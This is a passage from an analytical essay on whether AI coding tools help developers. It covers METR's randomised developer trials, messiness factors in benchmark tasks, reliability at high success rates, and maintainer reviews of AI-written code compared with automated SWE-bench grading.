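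Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on tasks that allowed AI, and waiting took about 4%. On a two-hour task that grew to 143 minutes, these would total roughly 19 minutes, less than the 23 minutes added. The developers should also have saved some time on typing and searching, so prompting and idle time probably contributed to the slowdown too. The calculation is rough because the recordings cover only some of the tasks.

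Developers used AI on more than 80% of the recorded tasks that allowed it and on only three of the 54 that didn't, so neither ignoring the tools nor breaking the rules explains the slowdown.

### Twenty-one possible causes

Becker and colleagues used the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks to sort their 21 possible causes of the slowdown.

| Judgement | Possible causes |
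|---|---|
| Likely (5) | Over-optimism about AI; familiarity with the project; large and complex projects; unreliable AI; unwritten context |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the trial; unrepresentative tasks; AI leading developers to do more than the task required; order of tasks; bias in recruitment; trading speed for ease; poorer first versions of pull requests; below-average skill with AI; slow AI responses; tools that don't get the best from the model |
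| Unlikely (6) | Unfamiliar code editor; cheating or under-use of AI; unfinished tasks; faulty measure of time; choice of statistical method; outdated models |

Over-optimism explains only why developers kept using AI when it was costing them time. Something else has to account for the lost time itself.

Familiarity with the project is one possible explanation, and it has the most direct support. Developers rated their experience with each type of task and whether they would need to look anything up. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew well and could do from memory. One developer, working for the first time with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points when a programmer saves or shares code), thought AI had saved him three hours. Another said that an agent had no chance of beating him in the specialised part of the code that he maintained. This fits the prediction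 that AI saves newcomers a larger share of their time than it saves maintainers. The gains at Google and among Peng's freelancers fit it too, but participants in those trials also used different tools on smaller tasks, so those results can't isolate the effect of familiarity.

The evidence about project size comes mostly from what the developers said. They said the AI changed unrelated parts of the code, or made as many errors as it fixed when a change touched many places. All the projects were large, so the trial had no small ones for comparison.

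Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. Three quarters of them read every line it wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing everything away and doing it by hand. The acceptance rate suggests that failed attempts were common enough to use up a good part of any saving. It isn't the success rate q from the earlier formula, since a developer may ask for many suggestions during one task.

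One developer's example of unwritten context was a line of code that looks unnecessary but has to stay because some old data depends on it. The AI didn't have this information, and he found such context very hard to explain in a prompt. Another developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the code to make a change.

Becker and colleagues call this analysis only suggestive, mainly because the number of tasks is small. If none of 21 factors mattered and each were tested independently at the usual 5% level, about one would still appear to matter by chance. The familiarity ratings exist only for the second half of the tasks, and the interviewers sometimes asked leading questions to check their own theories. Results from small groups are also fragile. An apparent benefit of long practice with Cursor disappeared after one developer corrected their hours of experience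 with it.

The likely causes are also hard to separate. A developer who has spent five years on a million-line project is familiar with it, works in a complex environment and knows a great deal that nobody has written down. One way to isolate the effect of project size would be to give the same developers work in small projects they know equally well.

One of the unclear causes is that developers may have done more work on each task when AI was allowed. If they added useful tests or features, the 19% slowdown overstates the loss. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work with AI allowed, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code may do no more than shorter code. Developers who said that AI had led them to do more were also slowed down less than the rest, whereas this explanation predicts that they would be slowed down more.

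### The follow-up in late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025, at a time when open-source developers were increasingly using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The new developers' projects were more varied and included smaller and younger ones. In February, METR (2026) published these estimates beside the earlier one:

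| Trial and developers | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result is enough to show that AI saved time. The evidence of a change since the first trial is stronger. The estimate moved from +19% to −18%, which means the time tasks take with AI fell by 31% relative to the time they take by hand. If the two estimates are independent, the published intervals imply a fall of between about 5% and 50%. This calculation is rough because the first estimate covers all 16 developers and the second covers only the ten who came back, working on different tasks.

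One likely cause of the original slowdown is that the projects were large and old. If that were a major problem for AI, it should have helped the new developers more, since their projects included smaller and younger ones, but their estimated saving was lower. The intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. METR also considers both estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

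### How the follow-up lost its most favourable cases

If some developers refused to take part, the measured saving is too small only if those developers benefited most from AI. That isn't certain, because the first trial showed that developers can be enthusiastic about a tool that slows them down. But developers' forecasts did identify the tasks on which AI did better, so their preferences are probably some guide to where the gains are.

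The tasks that 30% to 50% of the surveyed developers held back bias the result in the same direction. METR thinks the bias is limited because it affects a minority of developers and tasks, but a few long tasks can change the result a great deal. Suppose a developer submits 20 two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4%, and holds back one that would take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. Including that task would raise the saving in total hours from 4% to 33%. METR's type of regression, which gives short and long tasks roughly equal weight, would show about 14%. Both figures assume that the developer would have spent 20 hours on the task without AI, but many people would have skipped it.

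METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who think working without AI is a waste of time will want to be paid for it, so the lower rate probably put off keen AI users more than others. This also pushes the estimate towards a smaller time saving. The pay cut makes the two trials harder to compare too, because METR can't tell exactly how many people stayed away because of the money and how many because AI had improved. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes the main reason was higher expectations of AI.

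Even after submitting a task, some developers were less likely to finish it if they had to work without AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. The abandoned tasks would probably have taken longer than average, so leaving them out makes work without AI look faster than it is and AI appear to save less time. The regression corrects for difficulty that developers forecast, but it can't correct for problems they discovered halfway through.

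METR calls the recorded times unreliable when developers run several agents at once. A developer might start an agent, work on something unrelated and then count all the time until the agent finished, which would make AI look slow. Another might count only the minutes spent giving instructions and forget some of the checking, which would make AI look fast. It isn't clear which mistake was more common.

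Some developers said that code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI. Task times understate AI's benefit if developers used it to write more tests, and overstate it if they accepted worse code. Some developers also chose different kinds of task because they had agents, so time saved on those tasks may not mean an equal gain in value.

METR regards its figures as a likely lower bound on how much AI helped. It believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says the data are only very weak evidence of how much more.

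### Estimating what is missing

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, March 2026) used data released by METR to estimate how large the hidden gains might be. The estimated time saving from AI was about 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the developer who appeared to benefit most, it was 25%.

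TFD then assumed that half the developers and half the tasks were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data. Averaging the assumed results with the observed ones gave an overall saving of about 20%.

That figure is best read as an illustration. TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and picked a cut-off that produced a larger difference, which exaggerates how much tasks vary. The analysis also gives no confidence intervals, and the difference between 5% and 12% might be noise. But AI could help far more on the missing tasks than on any in the sample, as in the example above, where it saves 90% on a 20-hour task. TFD says that its method can't correct for data nobody collected.

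The 20% figure is much larger than the 6% in the raw data, but far below the claims of developers who say AI has multiplied their output. For AI to have doubled developers' speed, the tasks and people missing from this trial would have to be very different from the ones METR observed.

### Could selection explain the first result too?

The first trial probably had some of the same problems. Becker and colleagues recognised that heavy users of AI might have declined to join, although nobody mentioned this during recruitment. One participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to take part again, because they didn't want to give up AI on half their work. Another later wrote that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

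But missing tasks can't explain why AI slowed developers down on the tasks they did submit. The study randomised tasks after developers submitted them, so the comparison between those tasks was still fair. The missing tasks affect how far the 19% slowdown applies to the developers' other work. If they withheld enough tasks on which AI was very helpful, AI could have saved them time overall even in early 2025.

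For the tasks developers withheld to cancel a 19% slowdown on the rest, they would have to make up about 28% of all the work, measured by how long it takes by hand, if AI saved 50% of the time on them, or 17% if it saved 90%. It is doubtful that developers withheld that much work with such large savings, because AI neither saved nor lost time on the submitted tasks where they had the highest hopes for it. Abandoned tasks don't explain the slowdown either. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with AI allowed, and those who finished everything they had committed to were still 21% slower with AI.

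Selection therefore explains the second result better than the first. It could easily have hidden a substantial gain in late 2025, but to explain the early 2025 result it would have had to turn a gain into a loss. It also can't easily explain why AI looked better in the second trial, since refusals and withheld tasks had become more common, which should have made AI look worse.

The first trial is evidence of a level gap for experienced developers in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve most of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but developers were slower when they used it on comparable work in their own projects. The trials are much less informative about a trend gap. Usefulness seems to have risen during 2025, as benchmark scores did, but if the later estimate is only a lower bound, it isn't enough to establish that usefulness rose more slowly than scores.

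### Other ways to run the experiment

METR proposed six lines of research to replace or supplement the design. One is a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay. People who won't give up AI for half their work over several months might do so for a few days, and METR could check more closely that they finished every task. But a short trial would cover less varied work.

Another option is to return to fixed tasks, as in the web-server study. Developers can't withhold a task that someone else has chosen, but the researchers then have to find one that resembles real work. METR has since tried fixed tasks in its November 2026 pilot, which compared people using two different models.

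METR also planned to keep collecting data on ordinary work. At the time, Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits (saved sets of code changes) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and agent transcripts record the work in much more detail than commits do. Nobody has to give up AI for such a study, so refusals aren't a problem, but it also has no comparison group working without AI. Questionnaires are even easier, and METR (2026) ran one in May, though the first trial is a good reason to doubt people's estimates of their own speed. METR is also building more tests of what agents can do by themselves. These avoid recruiting people altogether, but somebody still has to work out how much an agent with a given score would help a developer.

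The last option is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to pick tasks based on how they feel about doing them by hand. But the comparison would be between different people, whose speeds vary widely, so the trial would need many more participants to detect the same effect. Recruitment would also be harder, because participants might have to work entirely without AI. Microsoft had a similar problem in 2023. Cui and colleagues report that its trial ended early because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot, which was then little more than an advanced autocomplete.

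## Messy tasks, missing context and reliability within benchmark data

Trials of real work can't easily show why AI sped up or slowed down the work, because vague goals, unwritten knowledge and unreliable output often occur in the same task. But benchmark tasks vary in how messy they are, so researchers can check whether AI does worse on the messier ones and whether it improves on them more slowly.

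### Sixteen signs of messiness

Kwa and colleagues did this for the tasks in their time-horizon suite that take a person a minute or more, about 100 in all. Two contractors and a researcher marked whether each task had each of 16 factors that tend to make real work harder. The number of factors present is the task's messiness score. Six of the factors are:

| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Limited resource | The agent can ask a checking program about its answer only a few times |
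| Irreversible mistakes | An early error permanently lowers the best score the agent can still reach |
| Changing environment | A market's prices move while the agent is deciding what to buy |
| Unclear cause and effect | A computer system slows down at random, so the agent can't tell whether its own change was to blame |
| Unstated purpose | The agent trains a model that meets every stated target but takes a minute to produce each word |
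| No means of checking | The task comes with no tests or scoring script |

The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that a job like writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, higher than any of their tasks.

AI agents did worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. If two tasks each take a person an hour, but one has a messiness score of 2 and the other 6, a model that succeeds at the tidier task 60% of the time would succeed at the messier one about 28% of the time.

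Models have a substantially shorter time horizon on messier tasks. On the success curve used earlier, with a slope of 0.86, four extra points of messiness lower a 50% success rate as much as making the task six times longer. A model with a one-hour horizon on typical benchmark tasks would therefore have a horizon of about ten minutes on tasks four points messier. This estimate is rough and can't be extended to very messy work, because if each point of messiness lowers the success rate by eight percentage points, seven extra points would take a 50% success rate below zero.

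The penalty may also be overstated because Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time. They warned that adjustments based on the scores would probably work less well for models released much later.

They also found a task on which OpenAI's o1 did better when the task was messier. The task was to find a fact in a collection of documents, and they made it messier by giving the files and folders meaningless names and telling the agent less about where to look. The time people took rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", so o1 often searched for that phrase, failed to find it because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading clue, it searched more widely. This was a single task, but it shows that different things can be difficult for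 people and for AI.

### Whether messy work improved more slowly

Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half to test whether AI performance also improves more slowly on messier tasks. In both halves, success rates on tasks that take a person less than an hour had risen by about 40 percentage points since January 2023. They found no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

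This is the most direct evidence that messiness causes only a level gap, but it can't rule out a moderate trend gap. If horizons started at the same level and doubled every seven months on clean tasks and every nine on messy ones, then after two years a model that succeeded at half of the clean tasks of a given length would succeed at about 39% of messy tasks of the same length. With only about 50 tasks in each half, chance could easily create or hide that 11-point difference. But if these rates continued for five years, the horizon on clean tasks would be almost four times as long as on messy ones.

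Equal percentage-point gains also don't necessarily mean equal growth in time horizons. GPT-3.5 scored zero on the messier half of the tasks, so its score can't serve as the starting point for calculating a doubling time for that half.

The larger problem is that the suite almost entirely lacked some kinds of mess. A program could score every task, none involved working with other autonomous agents, and very few carried a severe penalty for a single mistake. Comparing tasks within the suite therefore can't show how fast AI is improving at these messier kinds of work. Kwa and colleagues accepted that progress might be meaningfully slower on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

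METR also looked for a slower trend on real software issues, using results from SWE-bench Verified. Time horizons doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 104 days on METR's own suite for models from 2024. The faster rate may come from poor time estimates. Four issues that reviewers had marked as taking under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating how long easy issues take makes weak models look worse than they are, which exaggerates later progress. SWE-bench Verified includes only clearly described issues, so the comparison covers real work that is not especially messy.

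The original split covered models only up to early 2025. METR's higher ratings for AI-designed evaluations in November 2026, described earlier, suggest that newer models are getting better at some work that no program can grade, but they can't show whether this improvement is as fast as the improvement on benchmarks.

In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry called the mix of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in the ordinary time horizon, ahead of the choice of statistical method. In the original suite, messier tasks tended to take people longer. If a suite's long tasks are unusually clean, a model's measured horizon can be longer without the model being any better at long work in general.

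### Newcomers and insiders

A task's description doesn't show how much the person doing it already knows. To measure the value of that knowledge, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors issues from one of METR's own software projects and compared their times with those of the project's maintainers, who were 5 to 18 times faster.

| Maintainer's time (minutes) | Contractor's time (minutes) | Ratio | Extra time (minutes) | Contractor's score |
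|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81 | 16 | 76 | 1 |
| 5 | 69 | 14 | 64 | 1 |
| 5 | 93 | 19 | 88 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 113 | 6 | 93 | 0.25 |

These are only four issues, and the contractor's solutions to two of them were incomplete. Small errors in the maintainers' times would also change the ratios substantially. If a five-minute job really took seven minutes, a ratio of 16 would fall to 12.

The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers' times. The issue in the third row required simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer finished it in less than five minutes, but none of the agents' roughly 30 attempts succeeded. The contractors' problem was often that they didn't know the project's tools. The agents knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

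*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that the standard time horizon is the wrong measure for predicting when AI will automate programming. The measure is based on how long tasks take people who are new to the code, but people who know the code do most software work. METR had tried to reduce the problem by designing tasks that need little context. According to the critique, that puts people and AI on equal terms only by removing an advantage people have at work. The objection is sound if the question is whether AI can replace a maintainer, but a newcomer's time is the right comparison for a company choosing between an AI and a freelancer for a job.

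How far the horizon shrinks depends on whether insiders are faster by a constant ratio or save a fixed amount of time. The contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than insiders on each of the four issues, with an average of 80. That looks like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the project, although three of the four issues were so short that the data are inconclusive. The table below converts three horizons from newcomers' times to insiders' times.

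| Horizon in newcomer time | Insider 5 times faster | Insider 18 times faster | Insider saves 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | None |
| 4 hours 49 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 58 minutes | 16 minutes | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 8 hours | 2 hours 13 minutes | 38 hours 40 minutes |

If missing context multiplies task time by a constant ratio, the gap in level between benchmark scores and usefulness to insiders stays the same. If it adds a fixed amount of time, a model with a short horizon is almost useless to an insider, but the added time hardly matters for a model with a week-long horizon. Usefulness to insiders would then rise faster than the benchmark, whereas the usual worry is that it rises more slowly. But adding only 80 minutes is probably far too little for large jobs. Kwa and colleagues note that new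 employees can take from a few weeks to more than a year to learn a job fully.

An insider also has little to gain from delegating a job that takes five minutes by hand, because someone has to review the result. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review each AI solution. If a five-minute fix took that long to review, AI would have to succeed more than 70% of the time to save any time, before counting the time spent writing the prompt. Simple fixes were quicker to review than average, so the threshold for them is lower, but the possible saving is still small.

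### Which result should have been the headline?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR should have led with the results on its messier tasks. METR's chart shows that no model scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks that take a person a minute or more. METR introduced its messiness factors to capture differences between its tasks and difficult real work, so Witkin thinks the messier half came closest to what readers wanted to know. He also thinks this result would have attracted far less attention than a graph of rapidly growing time horizons.

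The 30% figure covers models up to early 2025, so it is now only of historical interest. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, so the low score on the messier half overstates the effect of messiness alone. The eight-point penalty, which adjusts for length, is a better estimate of that effect. But Witkin has a good case about how useful the models were. Someone deciding in March 2025 whether to give an AI a poorly specified job would have learned more from the score on the messier half than from a 50-minute horizon.

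In a January note for METR (2026), Kwa listed missing context, vague goals and messiness among the ways METR's benchmarks differ from real work. He still stood by the rate of growth, which he considered more important than "the exact time horizon of any particular model". The messiness results give him limited support, since a graph based on the messier half of the tasks would have started lower but probably risen at a similar rate.

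Witkin replies that the benchmark's errors may not be uniform. If it overstates the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, it also overstates the growth in time horizons. He suspects it does, because engineers with the right expertise might finish long tasks much sooner, while very short tasks leave little room for improvement. METR also paid people by the hour, which he thinks encouraged them to work slowly, although it offered bonuses for speed.

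Even a large error of this kind would not remove the long-run trend. Between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, horizons grew from about two seconds to 50 minutes, a factor of 1,500. If the longest tasks took a fifth as long as METR thought, growth would still be 300-fold, and the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about nine. But the same error could account for most of the apparent progress over a single year. Kwa raises a related concern that METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025, because it had no human timings for most of its longer tasks.

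METR's four internal issues are some evidence against Witkin's suspicion. The contractors' relative disadvantage was largest on the five-minute jobs and much smaller on the 20-minute one. If that pattern held across the suite, correcting for expertise would reduce the time estimates most for the shortest tasks and make growth look faster, but four issues are too few to show that the pattern holds.

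Witkin's argument about leaked answers is harder to dismiss. METR drew most of its suite from a larger collection of tasks, and it acknowledged that about a third of the tasks in that collection had public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task groups METR used and found that 21 of those consisted of tasks that were public or had public solutions. If newer models had seen more of those answers in training, the leaks would distort the trend in measured performance as well as its level.

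### Looking for the properties that matter

If messiness explains where AI fails, researchers should be able to identify which properties of tasks are responsible. A researcher working with METR's task data tried to do this in 2026 with newer models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex). For each task, the researcher calculated how far the models' success rates were above or below what the task's length predicted. GPT-5.4 then explored the task's environment and answered about 25 questions about its properties, most of them yes-or-no. The questions included whether an agent could check its score with little effort, whether it could recover from mistakes, and whether the task resembled work that AI companies probably use in training.

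Almost none of the properties helped explain the results. The three that the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one of those effects was the opposite of what was expected. Among the wider set, only one property had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. Models did better on tasks that an agent could solve by combining known methods, but this result was barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

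This is surprising, because many people believe that AI is best at work it can easily check, and Kwa and colleagues had found that their messiness score explained about a quarter of the variation left over after length. The results may differ because adding up 16 factors can reveal a pattern too weak to detect in any one of them. GPT-5.4's ratings may also have been unreliable, or newer models may have overcome some of the problems older ones had. The researcher still believes that AI's abilities are very uneven and attributes the result mostly to the method and the data. All the tasks could be graded automatically, and most were in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so the properties that matter most may hardly have varied. Tasks that are nearly all easy to check can't reveal much about how AI performs when checking is hard.

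The result is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to know exactly which features of a software task make AI fail, but it isn't good evidence that messiness has stopped mattering. SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance jobs, produced another puzzling result. The price of a job should roughly reflect how long it takes an engineer, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why.

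### When half the time isn't enough

Epoch AI argued that the high success rates many jobs need are enough by themselves to shrink the time horizon more than tenfold.

On the success curve described earlier, with a 50% horizon of h and a slope of β, the horizon at any other success rate q is:

h × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

Epoch AI noticed that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80%, which quadruples the required odds of success, cut the horizon to about a quarter. This corresponds to a slope of 1. The table extends this relationship to higher success rates.

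| Required success rate | Horizon if the 50% horizon is 1 hour | Horizon if the 50% horizon is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 minutes | 10 hours |
| 95% | 3 minutes | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 24 minutes |

The last row is very uncertain because METR's suite can't measure such high success rates. With a slope of 0.86 instead of 1, the final figure would be about 11 minutes. But the table shows how a model could finish half of a set of week-long tasks and still need checking on tasks that take half an hour.

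If the slope of the curve relating success rate to task length stays the same, a stricter standard divides every model's horizon by the same factor, so horizons are shorter but grow at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons had grown at a similar rate to 50% horizons, but this is weaker support than it seems because METR calculates both from the same two-parameter curve. In his January note, Kwa points out that better results on tasks a model usually fails can even lower its estimated 80% horizon.

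METR's human contractors succeeded at only about half of the tasks lasting an hour, and the method used for AI models would give them a time horizon of about 1.5 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that researchers should compare AI with human success rates on tasks of each length, because requiring a fixed success rate understates progress on long tasks. The comparison is reasonable in principle, but the human data are poor. Many contractors lacked the right expertise or gave up early. METR's payment scheme encouraged them to give up by making it profitable to move on to another task. Employees working on familiar code are less likely to lack expertise or give up.

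High success rates matter even more when tasks depend on one another. Epoch AI argues that real jobs are bundles of tasks that people can't easily separate. For example, to follow up on a conversation about a project, an AI needs to know what was discussed, which might mean recording conversations at work. If a job has ten steps and an AI gets each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it completes the whole job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. A person can check each step, but that takes time and requires knowing how the steps fit together.

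Benchmarks can also measure reliability directly by repeating questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions, the average fell to 86%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

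Even models that aren't especially erratic can show a drop of this size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four out of four answers right only 89% of the time. The questions were also unusually likely to expose mistakes. Kelly and colleagues started each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, and they looked for failures that people would find shocking. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and every question needed only a single reply. The 86% therefore doesn't estimate how often coding agents succeed, but it shows how much a single-try score can overstate reliability for someone who needs the right answer every time.

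*EarthRecord (2026)* repeated longer tasks, with agents answering each of 226 questions about land change three times using satellite images and other records. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in all three attempts on 193 questions, in one or two on 13, and in none on 20. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model on this test, was right in only one or two attempts on 100 questions, so a user would often have no way to predict whether its next attempt would succeed. Most of Opus 5.5's failures were on questions it got wrong every time, so trying again would rarely help. But repeated failures are easier to learn from, and a regular user might discover which questions not to give it.

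## Human reviewers against automated graders

A program graded every task in the time-horizon suite, so comparing those tasks can't show what happens when a person decides whether the work is good enough. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers of real projects reviewed AI-written changes that a program had already graded.

Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes covering 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two were from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (which runs tests). Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models wrote all the changes: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newest of the five dates from autumn 2025.

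The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of their projects as they were before each fix. METR didn't tell them who or what had written a change, though they may sometimes have guessed from its style. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason. They also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable. The usual automatic checks don't run on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. Because nobody had instructed the agents to write tests, METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

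### Adjusting for maintainers who refuse good code

One maintainer may refuse code that another would accept. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the human-written changes that had originally fixed these issues. The projects had merged these changes years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept a model's work on 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 50%. The automated scores need no adjustment, since all the human changes pass the tests.

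After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). METR's adjusted and unadjusted results together imply averages of about 58% for the automated grader and 33% for the maintainers, so the maintainers would reject a little over 40% of the work that passed the automated grader, which METR rounds to half. Without the adjustment, they rejected about 60% of that work, compared with 32% of the human changes. The implicit-requirements explanation predicted this difference.

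The baseline is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere between about 55% and 81%, and METR's standard errors don't include this sampling error. The gap would still be roughly 16 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end. Maintainers may also have accepted some human changes more readily because they recognised them as already part of their projects, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted AI scores too low.

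The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Maintainers saw several attempts at the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient over time.

### Whether acceptance rose more slowly

The gap between adjusted acceptance and the automated score is well established for these models, but the evidence that it is widening is much weaker. Adjusted acceptance rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the 95% confidence interval (about −1 to 20) includes zero.

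The estimate also depends heavily on GPT-5, whose changes maintainers often rejected. GPT-5 wasn't the leading model on this benchmark when it was released. When METR counted only models that were, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so acceptance could be rising much more slowly than test scores or much faster. The trend also varied by project. Acceptance fell further behind test scores each year at Sphinx and pytest but seemed to be catching up at scikit-learn, though that last result could be noise.

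Even the 9.6-point difference would be a gap between the trends only in percentage points. METR's figures imply that the automated score was rising by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. But acceptance was lower to begin with, so the two were growing at about the same proportional rate, each by roughly half of its own average per year.

The comparison looks different again when measured in time horizons, which METR estimated twice for each model, once from the test results and once from the maintainers' decisions.

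| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

From the first model to the last, the horizon grew about twelvefold when the tests graded the work and fourfold when the maintainers did. METR warns against reading a trend into these figures. The issues in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in how long they take to fix, and the benchmark records those times only in broad bands, such as 15 minutes to an hour, so a horizon of two minutes is an extrapolation. The confidence interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months.

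*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers only the merge rates and disputes the slowly rising line that METR drew through them. The table gives some reason for doubt, since neither Opus 4 nor GPT-5 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the maintainers' decisions. But Sonnet 4.5 did, and five models from a little over a year are too few to distinguish a plateau from a slow rise. The study includes no model from 2026, so it can't show whether the gap has since widened or closed.

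### Why maintainers refused

The maintainers could reject a change because it didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example needlessly long or inconsistent with the project's standards. Some changes that passed the tests didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which are faults the tests are meant to catch.

The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Maintainers accepted changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet much more often than those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 3.7 Sonnet also produced more changes that passed the tests without fixing the issue. Opus 4 barely raised the acceptance rate, but it passed the tests on many issues where 3.7 Sonnet had failed them, and there the maintainers objected only to the quality of its code. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, which helps explain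 why it does so badly in the right-hand column of the table.

Counting only acceptances would miss the progress that Opus 4 made. A working fix that needs tidying counts as a refusal, just like one that the developer has to start again, even though it leaves the developer better off.

METR also tried a more forgiving standard, under which a change succeeded if it passed the tests and the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard. The AI scores under it were still only about half of the automated scores, so many of the rejected changes needed more than minor fixes.

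METR first made this comparison in August 2025, on a much smaller scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two of the projects in the developer trial, and METR staff, who weren't maintainers of those projects, reviewed 15 of its changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, three had inadequate documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. These problems were about as common among the 11 changes that failed the tests, which suggests that writing working code and meeting a project's other standards were fairly separate skills, although four passing changes are a very small sample.

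None of the 15 changes was ready to merge. This result was harsher than the one in 2026, partly because the 2025 reviewers counted missing tests as a fault and the 2026 reviewers ignored them. The earlier tasks were also much larger, with human fixes that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The two results therefore can't show whether models improved in between, but they suggest that the gap is wider for large changes to strict projects than for the small fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

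### Faulty tests and leaked answers

METR assumed in its study that maintainers would also have refused any change that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 issues, maintainers disagreed with a failing grade on only one. OpenAI found far more faults in the tests when it looked at the hardest issues. It had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and it stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some tests reject correct answers and that models have seen some of the answers in training.

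OpenAI audited the 138 issues that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in about 82 (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited issues, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8% of the issues, the tests check for things that aren't in the issue description. For example, one human fix corrected three separate bugs in a mathematics library, and its tests cover all three, but the agent is told about only one.

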